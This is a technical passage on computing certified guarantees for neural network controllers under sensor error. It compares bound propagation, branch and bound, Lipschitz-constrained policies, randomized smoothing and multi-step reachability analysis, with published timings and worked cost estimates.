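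The full version also solves two linear programs for each hidden neuron after the first layer, one for each end of the neuron's range. The example network needs 128 programs for its second hidden layer and 11 for the lower bounds on its outputs, or 139 at every control step. Fewer are needed if faster bounds have already shown that some neurons are stable.

Weng and colleagues compared Fast-Lin with linear programming on MNIST classifiers in 2018, using one CPU core. As in their other timings, each run time covers a search for the largest certifiable error.

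| Hidden layers × neurons | Perturbation set | Fast-Lin | Linear programming | Certified error with Fast-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1,024 | Box | 0.156 s | 20.8 s | 8.9% smaller |
| 1 × 1,024 | Euclidean ball | 0.128 s | 195 s | 15.8% smaller |
| 2 × 1,024 | Box | 1.12 s | 52.7 s | 8.7% smaller |
| 2 × 1,024 | Euclidean ball | 0.906 s | 714 s | 11.7% smaller |

Across all their tests, Weng and colleagues' fast methods were 33 to 14,000 times faster than linear programming. The errors certified by the two approaches usually differed by about 10 per cent, and by up to 35 per cent. Linear programming was infeasible for networks with more than 4,000 neurons.

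If the search took 15 rounds, linear programming would take about 1.4 seconds to run the single round a controller needs, for the smallest network and a box-shaped input region. Processors and solvers have improved since 2018, so these times are a historical comparison.

### Branch and bound

The bounds remain somewhat loose even with the best slopes or a linear program. In the earlier example, the network $\max(0, x_1 + x_2) - \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ with both inputs between 0.5 and 1.5, the true minimum is 1, but Fast-Lin certifies only 0.5. Tuning the slopes doesn't improve this bound, because it depends on the second neuron's upper line, which has no adjustable slope. The linear program also gives 0.5.

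Branch and bound removes this slack by splitting the problem into cases. If the second neuron is inactive, the network computes $x_1 + x_2$, which is at least 1. If it is active, the network computes $2x_2$, which is also at least 1. One of these cases must hold, so 1 is a certified lower bound, and it is exact.

In a larger network, the computer splits one unstable neuron, bounds both cases and continues with those that could still contain the minimum. As *BaB-ND* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) explains, a case can be discarded if its lower bound is above the network's output at an input already tested. That output is an upper limit on the true minimum, so the minimum cannot lie in the discarded case. A good bound therefore eliminates many combinations of neuron states at once.

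In the worst case, the search eliminates no cases. With $k$ unstable neurons, the search tree can have $2^{k+1} - 1$ cases, each with its own bound calculation. The table gives the totals for the example network, assuming every case takes one full round of Fast-Lin at 10 billion multiply-adds per second.

| Unstable neurons | Cases, at most | Time, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,047 | 0.02 s |
| 20 | 2.1 million | 20 s |
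| 30 | 2.1 billion | 5.6 hours |

These times exclude the linear programs that an exact answer may require once every neuron is fixed, since each combination of neuron states holds in only part of the box. Most searches take far less time than the worst case, so the run time varies widely between observations.

Early exact solvers were slow even on tiny networks. Reluplex took more than 10,000 times as long as Weng and colleagues' methods on MNIST networks with 20 neurons per hidden layer, and it could not handle 100 neurons. Mixed-integer programming, another exact method, gives each unstable neuron a variable that must be 0 or 1. Shen and colleagues tried it on a robot that pushes an object to a target, with a neural network predicting the object's motion. They tested 36 settings, varying the network's size and the number of steps planned ahead. With a limit of 300 seconds, the solver found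 the best plan in six settings, a worse plan in three, and no plan in the other 27.

Their own branch-and-bound planner handled 20 steps with a network of more than 500,000 parameters, but it does not produce certificates. To save time, it estimates the hidden neurons' ranges from sampled inputs, and these ranges can be too narrow. This is acceptable for finding a good plan, but the planner's run times don't show how long a proof would take.

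Verifiers that give proofs now often combine fast linear bounds with exact search, using the bounds to discard cases. Le and colleagues note that bound-propagation tools have won every recent edition of VNN-COMP, an international competition for neural network verifiers. A few difficult cases may take minutes offline, but a control loop has to allow time for them at every step.

Splitting the input box into a fixed number of smaller boxes avoids the unpredictable run time. The lowest bound over all the smaller boxes is valid for the whole box, and each bound is usually tighter because fewer neurons are unstable. In the two-neuron network, halving the range of $x_1$ raises the certified minimum from 0.5 to 0.67. If only two of the example network's inputs are uncertain, a 4 by 4 grid takes 16 rounds of Fast-Lin, or about 875,000 multiply-adds. That equals the computation in 161 forward passes,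 but it is the same at every step, and a processor can handle the boxes in parallel. With ten uncertain inputs, halving every range already produces 1,024 boxes.

### Does a tighter bound change the action?

Everett and colleagues tested whether the extra computation would help CARRL, which chooses the action with the highest certified lower bound. In the collision-avoidance task, they replaced Fast-Lin with the full linear program and compared the two versions over 60 episodes. For assumed position errors below 0.1, both versions chose the same action on more than 99 per cent of time steps, and their average rewards were close. Their choices differed more often for larger errors.

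The two methods can choose the same action because the choice depends only on which lower bound is highest. Suppose the linear program gives three actions lower bounds of 0.50, 0.42 and 0.30, and Fast-Lin gives 0.44, 0.35 and 0.21. Every Fast-Lin bound is lower, but the first action still has the highest one. The choice would switch to the second action only if Fast-Lin underestimated the first by at least 0.08 more than the second.

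Everett and colleagues prove that CARRL chooses the same action as a controller with exact minima if a single strictly increasing function converts the exact minima into the computed bounds. Bounds that are all loose by the same amount meet this condition. The bounds for different actions pass through the same hidden layers, so their errors are probably similar, although the final weights differ.

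A certificate depends on the actual values of the bounds. If a task requires a guaranteed Q-value of at least 0.48, the linear program's bound of 0.50 is sufficient and Fast-Lin's 0.44 is not, even though both methods choose the same action. Training error can also change the certificate without changing the action. If the network's Q-values may differ from the true ones by up to 0.05, lowering every action's lower bound by 0.05 leaves their order unchanged, as Everett and colleagues point out. But CARRL's certificate limits how far the chosen action can fall short of the best one by comparing an upper bound with a lower bound. Allowing for the error raises the upper bound by 0.05 and reduces the lower bound by 0.05, so the certified shortfall grows by 0.10.

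The divergence at larger errors comes from the lines that bound unstable neurons. If a neuron's input ranges from $-r$ to $r$, Fast-Lin's lower line falls to $-r/2$ at the left end, where the true output is 0. Doubling $r$ doubles this error. A larger perturbation set also makes more neurons unstable, so the differences in looseness between actions' bounds can grow larger than the gaps between those bounds.

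The 99 per cent figure comes from one task and one small network, with only two uncertain inputs. Bounds loosen with depth, so agreement could be lower in a deeper controller. The linear program is itself a relaxation, and both versions may sometimes have differed from the exact choice. Everett and colleagues do not report how long the linear program took. Their result supports Fast-Lin for small errors in a small network but does not show that tightness is unimportant in general.

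### Where loose bounds do harm

Loose bounds affect CARRL much as a larger assumed sensor error would. In the comparison with linear programs, Fast-Lin's looser bounds therefore did slightly better when the assumed error was too small for the attack, and slightly worse when it was too large. Tuning the controller in simulation can partly compensate for loose bounds by reducing the assumed error, but the guarantee then covers only that smaller set of errors. If the assumed error is already large, loose bounds add to the vehicle's excessive caution.

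Loose bounds can cause false alarms in a warning system, and if these occur at most steps, the bound calculation is wasted. Interval bounds certified none of the cases on Le and colleagues' image network, so their short run time was of no use.

Le and colleagues gained far more from a more accurate description of the error than from extra computation. In their radio link, an imperfect estimate of the channel rotates every received symbol by the same unknown angle. An ordinary box lets each symbol vary separately, so they added a linear layer at the front of the network that generates all the rotated symbols from two shared variables. With angles of up to 10 degrees, this raised the number of certified cases from 19 to 192 out of 350. Additional noise in the individual symbols remained a separate input.

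A mobile robot can have the same kind of error if its estimate of its own heading is wrong, because the measured positions of all nearby obstacles then rotate together. For five obstacles whose ten coordinates are the example network's inputs, two variables can replace the ten separate errors. Combining the extra layer with the first layer's weights takes 1,280 multiply-adds, and Fast-Lin with two uncertain inputs takes 54,656. The total is 55,936, compared with 93,056 for ten separate errors, and the perturbation set is smaller. Any independent errors in each position would have to stay in the model, which would reduce the saving.

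### Bounds that can stop early

α-CROWN suits a control loop because it can stop at any time after its first round and still return a valid bound. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid line, so the computer can keep the best bound so far and return it at the deadline. On a processor that completes 100 million multiply-adds per second, the first CROWN round for the example network takes about 1.3 milliseconds and each tuning step about 2.7, so 10 milliseconds is enough for the first round and three steps. The first round must always finish, so its worst-case execution time sets the minimum time allowance.

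Branch and bound can also stop early, since the lowest bound among the cases still open is valid for the whole perturbation set. That bound may not change for a long time, however, because every case that shares it has to improve before the overall bound can rise.

A linear program solver that improves a feasible solution step by step approaches the minimum from above, so its intermediate values are not valid lower bounds. But every linear program has a dual, a second program whose feasible solutions all give lower bounds on the first one's minimum. A solver that works on the dual can therefore stop as soon as it finds a feasible solution and still return a valid bound.

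A controller that only has to choose an action can often finish before its time allowance runs out. Running the network on a few perturbed observations gives an upper limit on each action's worst case. If the leading action has a certified lower bound of 0.55 and every other action scores below 0.55 on at least one tested observation, no other action can have a better worst case, so tightening the bounds further cannot change the best choice. Each test takes one forward pass, compared with about 49 for a tuning step.

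If tightening stops at a time limit, the computer may have tightened the bounds for only some of the actions, which makes those actions look better than the rest. The chosen action's guarantee still holds, but the choice may depend on how busy the processor was, so engineers may be unable to reproduce it in a test. Running a fixed number of steps for all actions avoids this, provided the number is small enough for the slowest case to finish in time.

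## Certificates from Lipschitz constants and from random sampling

Interval and linear bounds follow the perturbation set through the network, so the computer must repeat the calculation for every observation. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast the output can change anywhere in the input space, so an engineer can compute it before the controller starts. Randomized smoothing runs the network on noisy copies of the observation and derives a statistical guarantee from the results, without needing access to the weights.

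### One constant for all observations

A network $f$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$ if, for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

Both norms here are Euclidean. If the true observation lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of the measured observation $x_0$, each output differs from its value at $x_0$ by at most $L\epsilon$, so the certified lower bound on output $j$ is $f_j(x_0) - L\epsilon$.

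The two-neuron network $\max(0, x_1 + x_2) - \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ again serves as an example, with both inputs observed as 1 and an error of up to 0.5 in each. Each of its two layers can increase the distance between two points by a factor of at most $\sqrt2$, and a ReLU never increases a distance, so $L = \sqrt2 \times \sqrt2 = 2$. The corners of the box lie 0.71 from its centre and the ordinary output is 2, so the lower bound is 2 − 2 × 0.71, or about 0.59. This takes only one multiplication and one subtraction, and it is tighter than Fast-Lin's 0.5 and the 0 from intervals. The Lipschitz upper bound of 3.41 is looser than the 3 from the other two methods.

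A single constant cannot help CARRL choose an action, because subtracting $L\epsilon$ from every score leaves the same action with the highest score, but it can support a warning. Two scores may move in opposite directions, but the Euclidean norm limits their combined change, so the gap between them shrinks by at most $\sqrt2 L\epsilon$. If the two best actions score 0.80 and 0.70, with $L = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the gap of 0.10 can shrink by at most 0.071, so the first action stays ahead. Bounding each score separately would not prove this, because the first score's lower bound and the second's upper bound are both 0.75.

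For the example network with 11 actions, this test takes about 20 comparisons to find the two highest scores, then one subtraction and one comparison with a stored number. The forward pass takes 5,440 multiply-adds, so the overhead ratio is about 1.004.

A Euclidean Lipschitz constant gives loose bounds over a box with many inputs. The corners of a box with error $\epsilon$ in each of $n$ inputs are $\epsilon\sqrt n$ from its center, which is 3.2 times $\epsilon$ for 10 inputs and 168 times $\epsilon$ for the 28,224 inputs of the Pong controller. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025), which concerns policies that imitate an expert, instead limits each layer's largest row sum of absolute weights. The product of these sums is a Lipschitz constant for the largest change in any one input, so it applies to a box directly. Interval bounds use the same absolute weights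 but track a separate radius for each neuron, so they are always at least as tight, although they require two forward passes that the constant avoids.

### Loose constants in ordinary networks

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, as Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) note in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*. The simplest upper bound is the product of the layers' spectral norms. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. This product is exact for the two-neuron network but too large for most networks, because the vector that one layer stretches most usually doesn't come out in the direction that the next layer stretches most. A random 64 by 64 matrix stretches its worst-case vector about twice as much as a typical vector, so the overestimate can grow with every layer.

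*Factored Diffusion Policies* (2026) describes LipSDP, a method that finds a tighter Lipschitz constant by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices. It takes more computation, but all of it happens offline. The constant still has to cover the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, including at observations that the controller may never receive.

Ordinary training can produce very steep networks. Barbara and colleagues searched an ordinary Pong policy for places where a small input change had a large effect and found a slope of 738, so any valid Lipschitz constant for that policy must be at least that large. With a score gap of 1, the test above would certify the action only for errors below about 0.001. Scaling the outputs down doesn't help, because dividing the final weights by 10 reduces both the constant and the gap tenfold. The network needs large gaps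 between actions and a small slope, which requires a different kind of training or architecture.

### Policies built to have a small constant

Barbara and colleagues compared four kinds of layer that fix the Lipschitz constant in advance. Spectral normalization divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) uses it for walking robots. An almost orthogonal layer (AOL) rescales the columns of the matrix, and training tends to give it weights that stretch most directions by a factor close to 1. A Cayley layer uses an exactly orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of every vector. A Sandwich layer puts the activation function between two matrices and constrains all three together, so either matrix may stretch some vectors as long as the whole layer does not.

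The table gives average scores for Pong, which range from −21 (worst) to 21 (best). The fourth column gives the size of the smallest Euclidean attack, in the paper's units, that made the policy lose on average. Policies that lost without an attack have no attack results.

| Layers | Certified constant | Steepest slope found | Score without attack | Smallest winning attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 738 | 20.1 | 19.5 |
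| Spectral normalization | 10 | 2.78 | −19.4 | – |
| Spectral normalization | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| AOL | 10 | 2.95 | −16.9 | – |
| AOL | 100 | 17.4 | 8.85 | 42.3 |
| Cayley | 10 | 8.99 | 17.8 | 154 |
| Cayley | 100 | 47.0 | 20.4 | 54.0 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | over 200 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 43.3 |

With a limit of 10, the policies with spectral normalization reached a slope of only 2.78 and lost almost every point. Sandwich policies with the same limit scored nearly as well as the ordinary network and withstood attacks at least ten times as large. The Cayley layers' constant was closer to the true slope, but the Sandwich policies were more robust, which Barbara and colleagues attribute to the wider range of functions that Sandwich layers can represent. The policies were tested against particular attacks, and a stronger attack might succeed with a smaller change.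 The paper does not report how many individual actions the constants would certify.

Some tasks need a steep policy. Swinging a pendulum upright is best done with abrupt reversals of torque, and in Barbara and colleagues' tests, limiting the Lipschitz constant to 3 harmed performance. With a limit of 4, a Sandwich policy scored −157, close to the ordinary network's −153 (0 would be perfect). Unlike the ordinary policy, it kept the pendulum upright when an attack shifted each observation by up to 0.11. If the output is the torque itself, a constant of 4 limits the effect of such an attack to 0.44 newton-metres at each step, out of a range from −1 to 1.

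Lipschitz bounds are convenient for controllers with continuous actions. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* trains networks to a prescribed Lipschitz constant and includes a drone model in which a change in thrust changes the next state by at most 0.05 times that amount. If the network's constant is 10 and the measurement is wrong by 0.1, the thrust changes by at most 1 newton, which in turn changes the next state by at most 0.05.

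Special layers need not slow down the finished controller. After training, an engineer can divide the weights by their spectral norms, or compute the orthogonal matrix, and store the result as ordinary weights. A Sandwich layer has two matrices, but the second can be multiplied into the first matrix of the next layer. Barbara and colleagues confirm that the whole network can be rewritten as an ordinary one, though they give no run times. *Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates* (2026) warns that spectral normalization adds nontrivial overhead and that strict methods can be unstable and too restrictive. The overhead probably falls mostly on training, where the weights change at every update.

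Some policies called "Lipschitz-constrained" have no certified constant. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) describes earlier humanoid controllers whose training penalised steep slopes, mainly to stop the robot from shaking. Such a penalty makes the policy smoother at the observations seen in training but does not guarantee a bound on its slope at others.

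### How noise produces a guarantee

Randomized smoothing makes a steep policy smooth by averaging over noise. The computer adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input, and the smoothed policy takes the action the network chooses most often. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the guarantee that most later work uses.

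Let $p$ be the probability that the network chooses action $a$ for a noisy copy of the observation. Moving the observation by a distance $\delta$ moves the centre of the noise by the same distance. The probability of $a$ falls most if the inputs that lead to $a$ lie on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. That boundary is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the old centre, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse. The probability after the move is therefore at least

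$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right).$$

This stays above one half, and $a$ remains the most frequent choice, as long as $\delta$ is smaller than the certified radius

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

If $p = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the radius is 0.23. The formula contains no weights or layer sizes, so it holds for any network.

### How many copies are needed

The computer cannot calculate $p$ exactly, so it estimates $p$ from $N$ noisy copies. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) sets out the usual procedure. The computer counts the copies that lead to $a$ and calculates a lower confidence limit $\underline p$, which exceeds the true $p$ with probability at most $\alpha$. If $\underline p$ is above one half, the certified radius is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\underline p)$; otherwise there is no certificate.

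When all $N$ copies agree, the limit is easy to derive. An action with true probability $p$ wins every time with probability $p^N$, and setting this equal to $\alpha$ gives $\underline p = \alpha^{1/N}$. The largest radius that $N$ copies can certify is therefore

$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\alpha^{1/N}\right).$$

At $\alpha = 0.001$, or 99.9 per cent confidence, certifying anything requires at least 10 copies. The table uses the same confidence level for larger samples.

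| Noisy copies | Multiply-adds, example network | Radius if all copies agree | Radius if 99% agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 million | 1.50σ | 1.35σ |
| 1,000 | 5.4 million | 2.46σ | 1.98σ |
| 10,000 | 54 million | 3.20σ | 2.21σ |
| 100,000 | 544 million | 3.81σ | 2.29σ |

Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, plus 100 to pick the class beforehand. *RRISE* (2026) puts the total for 50,000 ImageNet photographs at more than 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two minutes per photograph. Most of these copies add little to the radius. When 99 per cent of them agree, going from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the radius by only 16 per cent, because no sample size can raise it above 2.33σ. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (Seferis, Kollias and Cheng, 2024) reports that using 10 to 100 times fewer samples commonly reduces the radius by about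 20 per cent at the same confidence. *RRISE* proposes a surrogate that estimates the radius, but such an estimate would not be a certificate without a proven limit on its error.

The overhead ratio of smoothing is roughly $N$ for a network of any size. For the example network, 1,000 copies take 58 times as many multiply-adds as Fast-Lin. With eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, Fast-Lin takes as much computation as 780 forward passes, which is close to the 1,000 for smoothing. Smoothing needs no large coefficient matrices, which makes it practical for camera images. The copies do not depend on each other, so a GPU can process them in parallel, and the measured time ratio may be far below $N$.

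The confidence level applies to a single decision. Over an hour of operation, or 36,000 steps, an error probability of 0.001 per step allows up to 36 false certificates on average. Reducing the probability of any false certificate in that hour to 0.001 requires $\alpha$ to be 36,000 times smaller. With 10,000 copies in full agreement, this lowers the radius only from 3.20σ to 2.92σ. The calculation assumes that the noise is random and Gaussian. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) concerns attacks on smoothing through the pseudorandom number generator.

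More noise gives a larger radius, but it also makes the network's choices worse. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reports that, as $\sigma$ increased on CIFAR-10, the average radius for correctly classified images rose from 0.34 to 1.80. The average over all images, with misclassified images counted as having a radius of zero, rose to about 0.5 and then fell to 0.32.

### What runs at every control step

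Two papers apply smoothing to control policies. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents three algorithms, LOACT, LORE and GRE, and *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2022) presents one. All four use about 10,000 samples, which are forward passes during operation for two of the algorithms and whole episodes played offline for the other two.

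| Method | At every control step | Offline | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROP-LOACT | 10,000 noisy forward passes | Estimate of the range of Q-values | The current action |
| CROP-LORE | 10,000 noisy forward passes | Search through possible episodes | Total reward from one starting state |
| CROP-GRE | 1 noisy forward pass | 10,000 episodes | A percentile of the total reward |
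| Policy smoothing | 1 noisy forward pass | 10,000 episodes | The average total reward |

### CROP's certificate for each action

CROP-LOACT averages Q-values instead of counting votes. At every step, the computer evaluates 10,000 noisy copies, clips each Q-value to a range from $V_{\min}$ to $V_{\max}$, and takes the action with the highest average. Rescale the averages so that this range runs from 0 to 1, and write $q_1$ and $q_2$ for the best and second-best. The certified radius is

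$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Bigl(\Phi^{-1}(q_1 - \Delta) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2 + \Delta)\Bigr), \qquad \Delta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2N}}.$$

The margin $\Delta$ allows for sampling error. The rest of the formula is a Lipschitz certificate, since Wu and colleagues prove that $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(q)$ changes by no more than the observation does. The gap between the two actions' values can therefore shrink by at most twice the change in the observation.

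Wu and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.05$, which gives $\Delta = 0.012$ for 10,000 copies. If $q_1 = 0.60$ and $q_2 = 0.50$, the radius is 0.096σ. It would be 0.127σ with exact averages and 0.029σ with 1,000 copies. With 100 copies, $\Delta$ is 0.12 and there is no certificate. The radii are much smaller than in the voting table because the Q-values of competing actions often differ by only a small part of their full range. When certification fails, the controller still takes the action with the highest average.

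The 10,000 passes took between 2 and 9 seconds per step on GPUs of the GeForce GTX 1080 Ti to RTX 3090 generations, depending on the server's load. At that rate the controller would act at most once every two seconds. The arithmetic alone should take a fraction of a second, assuming the network needs about 10 million multiply-adds per image, which is typical for Atari. Much of the time probably went on other work, such as generating noise for every pixel, so better software could shorten each step.

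Certified training helps here too. On the Atari game Freeway, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the RADIAL-DQN policy of Oikarinen and colleagues reached a certified radius of 1.6 at $\sigma = 1$, while the radius of an ordinary DQN stayed low at every noise level. Wu and colleagues also smoothed CARRL on two tasks with small inputs. The run times of the two methods then multiply, because each of the 10,000 copies needs its own linear bounds.

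CROP-LORE runs the same calculation at each step but certifies the total reward. An offline search finds every action that the attacker could trigger in each state, follows all the resulting episodes and records the lowest reward. The search took from a few hours to five days and requires a deterministic environment. The certificate's confidence also falls with episode length. Wu and colleagues give it as $(1-\alpha)^M$, where $M$ is the number of states that could be attacked. With $\alpha = 0.05$, this is 60 per cent for 10 states but about 0.004 per cent for 200, the number of steps in their Atari episodes. They expect $M$ to be small because attackers can usually reach only a few steps, but a persistent sensor error affects every step.

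### Reward certificates from whole episodes

Under policy smoothing, the controller adds one noise sample to each new observation, runs the network once and acts. In the running example, it draws ten random numbers per step, so the overhead ratio is close to 1. The certificate comes from the total rewards of 10,000 episodes run beforehand with the noisy policy.

The guarantee assumes a limit $B$ on the attacker's total budget, the Euclidean norm of all the changes made during an episode. If the noisy policy reaches a given reward with probability $p$ without an attack, it still reaches it with probability at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma)$ under attack. A policy that normally wins 90 per cent of games would win at least 78 per cent for $B = \sigma/2$, 61 per cent for $B = \sigma$ and 24 per cent for $B = 2\sigma$. Applying the formula to every reward level gives a bound on the average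 reward. With 10,000 episodes and 95 per cent confidence, allowing for sampling error lowers each estimated probability by about 1.4 percentage points.

Kumar and colleagues prove that this holds even if the attacker watches the controller's actions and adapts. The worst attacker in the proof uses the whole budget on one input of the first observation. CROP-GRE uses a similar formula, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover adaptive attackers.

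In CartPole and a one-goal version of Pong, the average reward certified under any attack was higher than the reward measured for an undefended policy under an actual attack. The certificate failed for a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side has 21 goals. The proof allows for the possibility that an early disturbance spoils all later rewards, but each new round of Pong is almost a fresh start.

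A fixed total budget models an attacker who strikes at critical moments better than it models a sensor that is always slightly wrong. An error of size $\epsilon$ at each of $H$ steps uses a budget of $\epsilon\sqrt H$, or about 14$\epsilon$ over 200 steps. Keeping the budget $B$ below the noise level $\sigma$ therefore requires noise about 14 times as large as the sensor error. CROP-GRE has the same $\sqrt H$ factor. With 10,000 samples and episodes of 500 steps, it cannot certify any median reward once the error per step exceeds about 0.15$\sigma$.

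Reward certificates also cannot replace a bound on the current action. They describe the average or a percentile of reward over episodes like those sampled, so the controller cannot use them to detect that the current observation is risky. If the episodes came from a simulator, the guarantee holds only for the simulator, and differences from the real system must be accounted for separately.

The bounds can be tightened without adding run-time work. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2024) keeps the noisy policy unchanged and replaces the reward-level calculation with a convex optimisation problem. It fits the problem's variables on 1,000 episodes and computes the bound from 10,000 more at 99 per cent confidence. The bounds were tighter than those of Kumar and colleagues, especially in Freeway, though the advantage shrank as the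 noise grew. For each attack budget, the calculation took 0.016 seconds on CartPole, compared with 0.039 for the earlier method, and about 0.03 seconds for both on Freeway. These times presumably exclude playing the episodes. The method also covers attacks in which the sum of absolute changes to the observations is limited, and attacks that replace a limited number of the controller's actions. Against action attacks, the smoothed policy randomises its actions instead of its observations.

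## Bounds over several future control steps

Apart from the reward certificates, all the guarantees so far cover a single control step. They bound the network's output for the current observation but do not show where the system will be a few steps later. Suppose a robot is driving at 3 metres per second towards a wall 4 metres away and can slow by at most 1 metre per second each second. CARRL may correctly certify that full braking has the highest Q-value for every observation in the perturbation set, but the robot needs 4.5 metres to stop, so it still hits the wall. A Q-value estimates later rewards, but bounding it does not test that estimate against the robot's motion.

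Reachability analysis adds this check. It computes a set that is certain to contain the system's state after one step, another for two steps, and so on. If none of these sets touches the wall, the robot won't hit it during those steps.

### Passing a set through the loop

Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, write $f$ for one step of the controller and the physical system together. Starting from a set $\mathcal{X}_0$ of possible current states, the reachable sets are

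$$\mathcal{R}_0 = \mathcal{X}_0, \qquad \mathcal{R}_{t+1} = f(\mathcal{R}_t).$$

Computing these sets exactly is intractable, so the Reach-LP method computes larger sets that contain them. If the larger sets avoid all obstacles, the true sets do too, but if a larger set touches an obstacle, the result is inconclusive.

The basic version of Reach-LP assumes linear dynamics, $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + c$, where $u_t$ is the action. It repeats four operations:

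1. It widens the current state set by the sensor error, which gives every observation the network could receive.
2. It runs CROWN to enclose each action between two linear functions of the observation.
3. It substitutes these functions for $u_t$, so the bounds on the next state become linear functions of the current state.
4. It finds the minimum and maximum of each state variable with the dual norm formula. These values define the next box.

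The third operation preserves the link between the state and the action. A simpler method first bounds the action and then assumes that any action in that range could occur in any state. For example, suppose the system is $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$, the controller's action is $-x_t/2$, and $x_0$ lies between −1 and 1. The true range halves at every step. The simpler method allows an action of 0.5 at $x = 1$, so its range grows by half at every step. After five steps, its range is 243 times as wide as the true range.

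The same effect appears in a test on a double integrator, a point mass whose controller sets its acceleration. The controller had two hidden layers of five neurons each, and the computed sets covered five one-second steps. Everett and colleagues ran all the methods on an i7-6700K, the processor model used for the CARRL timings. The error is the computed set's excess area divided by the area of the smallest box around sampled states.

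| Method | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN bounds on the action alone | 0.023 s | 654,556 |
| Interval bounds on the action alone, with splitting | 0.888 s | 70,218 |
| Reach-LP | 0.017 s | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, 16 pieces | 0.263 s | 34 |
| Reach-SDP | 42.57 s | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 pieces | 670 s | 12 |

Reach-SDP is an earlier method based on semidefinite programming. It gives tighter sets than Reach-LP when neither splits the initial set, but it takes about 2,500 times as long. For a controller with ten hidden layers of five neurons, Reach-SDP took more than 800 seconds, while Reach-LP took less than 0.75 seconds. The errors are large partly because the controller probably drives the states close together, which makes the true set very small. An error of 34 in area means the box is about six times too wide in each direction.

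### The cost of T steps

Looking $T$ steps ahead takes $T$ rounds of network bounds and $T$ updates of the dynamics. If the computer splits the initial set into $P$ pieces and follows each one separately, the total is

$$C_{\text{total}} = P\,T\,(C_{\text{network}} + C_{\text{dynamics}}).$$

For linear dynamics with $n$ state variables and $k$ actions, the substitution takes about $2n^2k$ multiply-adds, usually far fewer than computing the network bounds takes.

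Everett and colleagues also tested a quadrotor with six state variables, three actions and a controller with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. One forward pass takes 1,312 multiply-adds. By the counting method used for linear bounds, one round of CROWN to bound each action from above and below takes 19,584, and the substitution takes 216. Computing bounds over 12 steps therefore takes about 238,000 multiply-adds, about 181 times as many as one forward pass. These counts leave out a few small layers added to enforce the limits on the actions.

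The measured time for the 12 steps was 0.11 seconds, slightly longer than one 0.1-second step. At 10 billion multiply-adds per second, the arithmetic would take about 0.02 milliseconds, so nearly all of the measured time was probably fixed software overhead, as in the CARRL timings. Even an embedded processor running at 100 million multiply-adds per second could finish in about 2.4 milliseconds with efficient code. The published time is therefore a poor guide to how fast a careful implementation could run.

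For the example network, ten steps of Fast-Lin take about 930,000 multiply-adds, equal to 171 forward passes. The saving from inputs known exactly mostly disappears after the first few steps, because an uncertain position makes the action uncertain, which makes the next velocity uncertain, and soon most inputs are known only to within a range.

The example network also chooses among 11 discrete headings. If its bounds leave two headings possible at every step, ten steps allow 1,024 sequences of headings. Following every sequence multiplies the work. Enclosing the results of each step in one box avoids this but makes the sets looser.

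### How errors accumulate

Any excess in one set carries over to the next, where it also loosens the network bounds. The excess can grow even without a network. If the dynamics rotate the state by 45 degrees at each step, a square ends up standing on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it is $\sqrt2$ times as wide. The next step rotates that box, and the width grows by the same factor again. After eight steps the true square is back in its original position, but the box is 16 times as wide. This growth is called the wrapping effect, and it affects any method that replaces a set by a simpler shape at every step.

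Taylor models reduce the wrapping effect by describing the state set with a polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error. DiffReach, the program presented in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, mainly uses the linear form

$$x = c + Az + r,$$

where the variables $z$ range over a fixed box and $r$ lies in a small interval. It then writes the bounds on the controller's action in terms of the same $z$. Converting the state set to a plain box before running CROWN would discard the relations between the state variables, which older tools of this kind typically do.

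DiffReach's bounds still loosen over long horizons. Its tests include a quadrotor whose controller has two hidden layers of 64 neurons, like the example network. At the original horizon, the median volume of the computed sets was 1.9 times that of densely sampled states. At five times that horizon, the computed sets had grown to infinite volume in 42 per cent of the test cases, and the median ratio for the remaining cases was 18.6.

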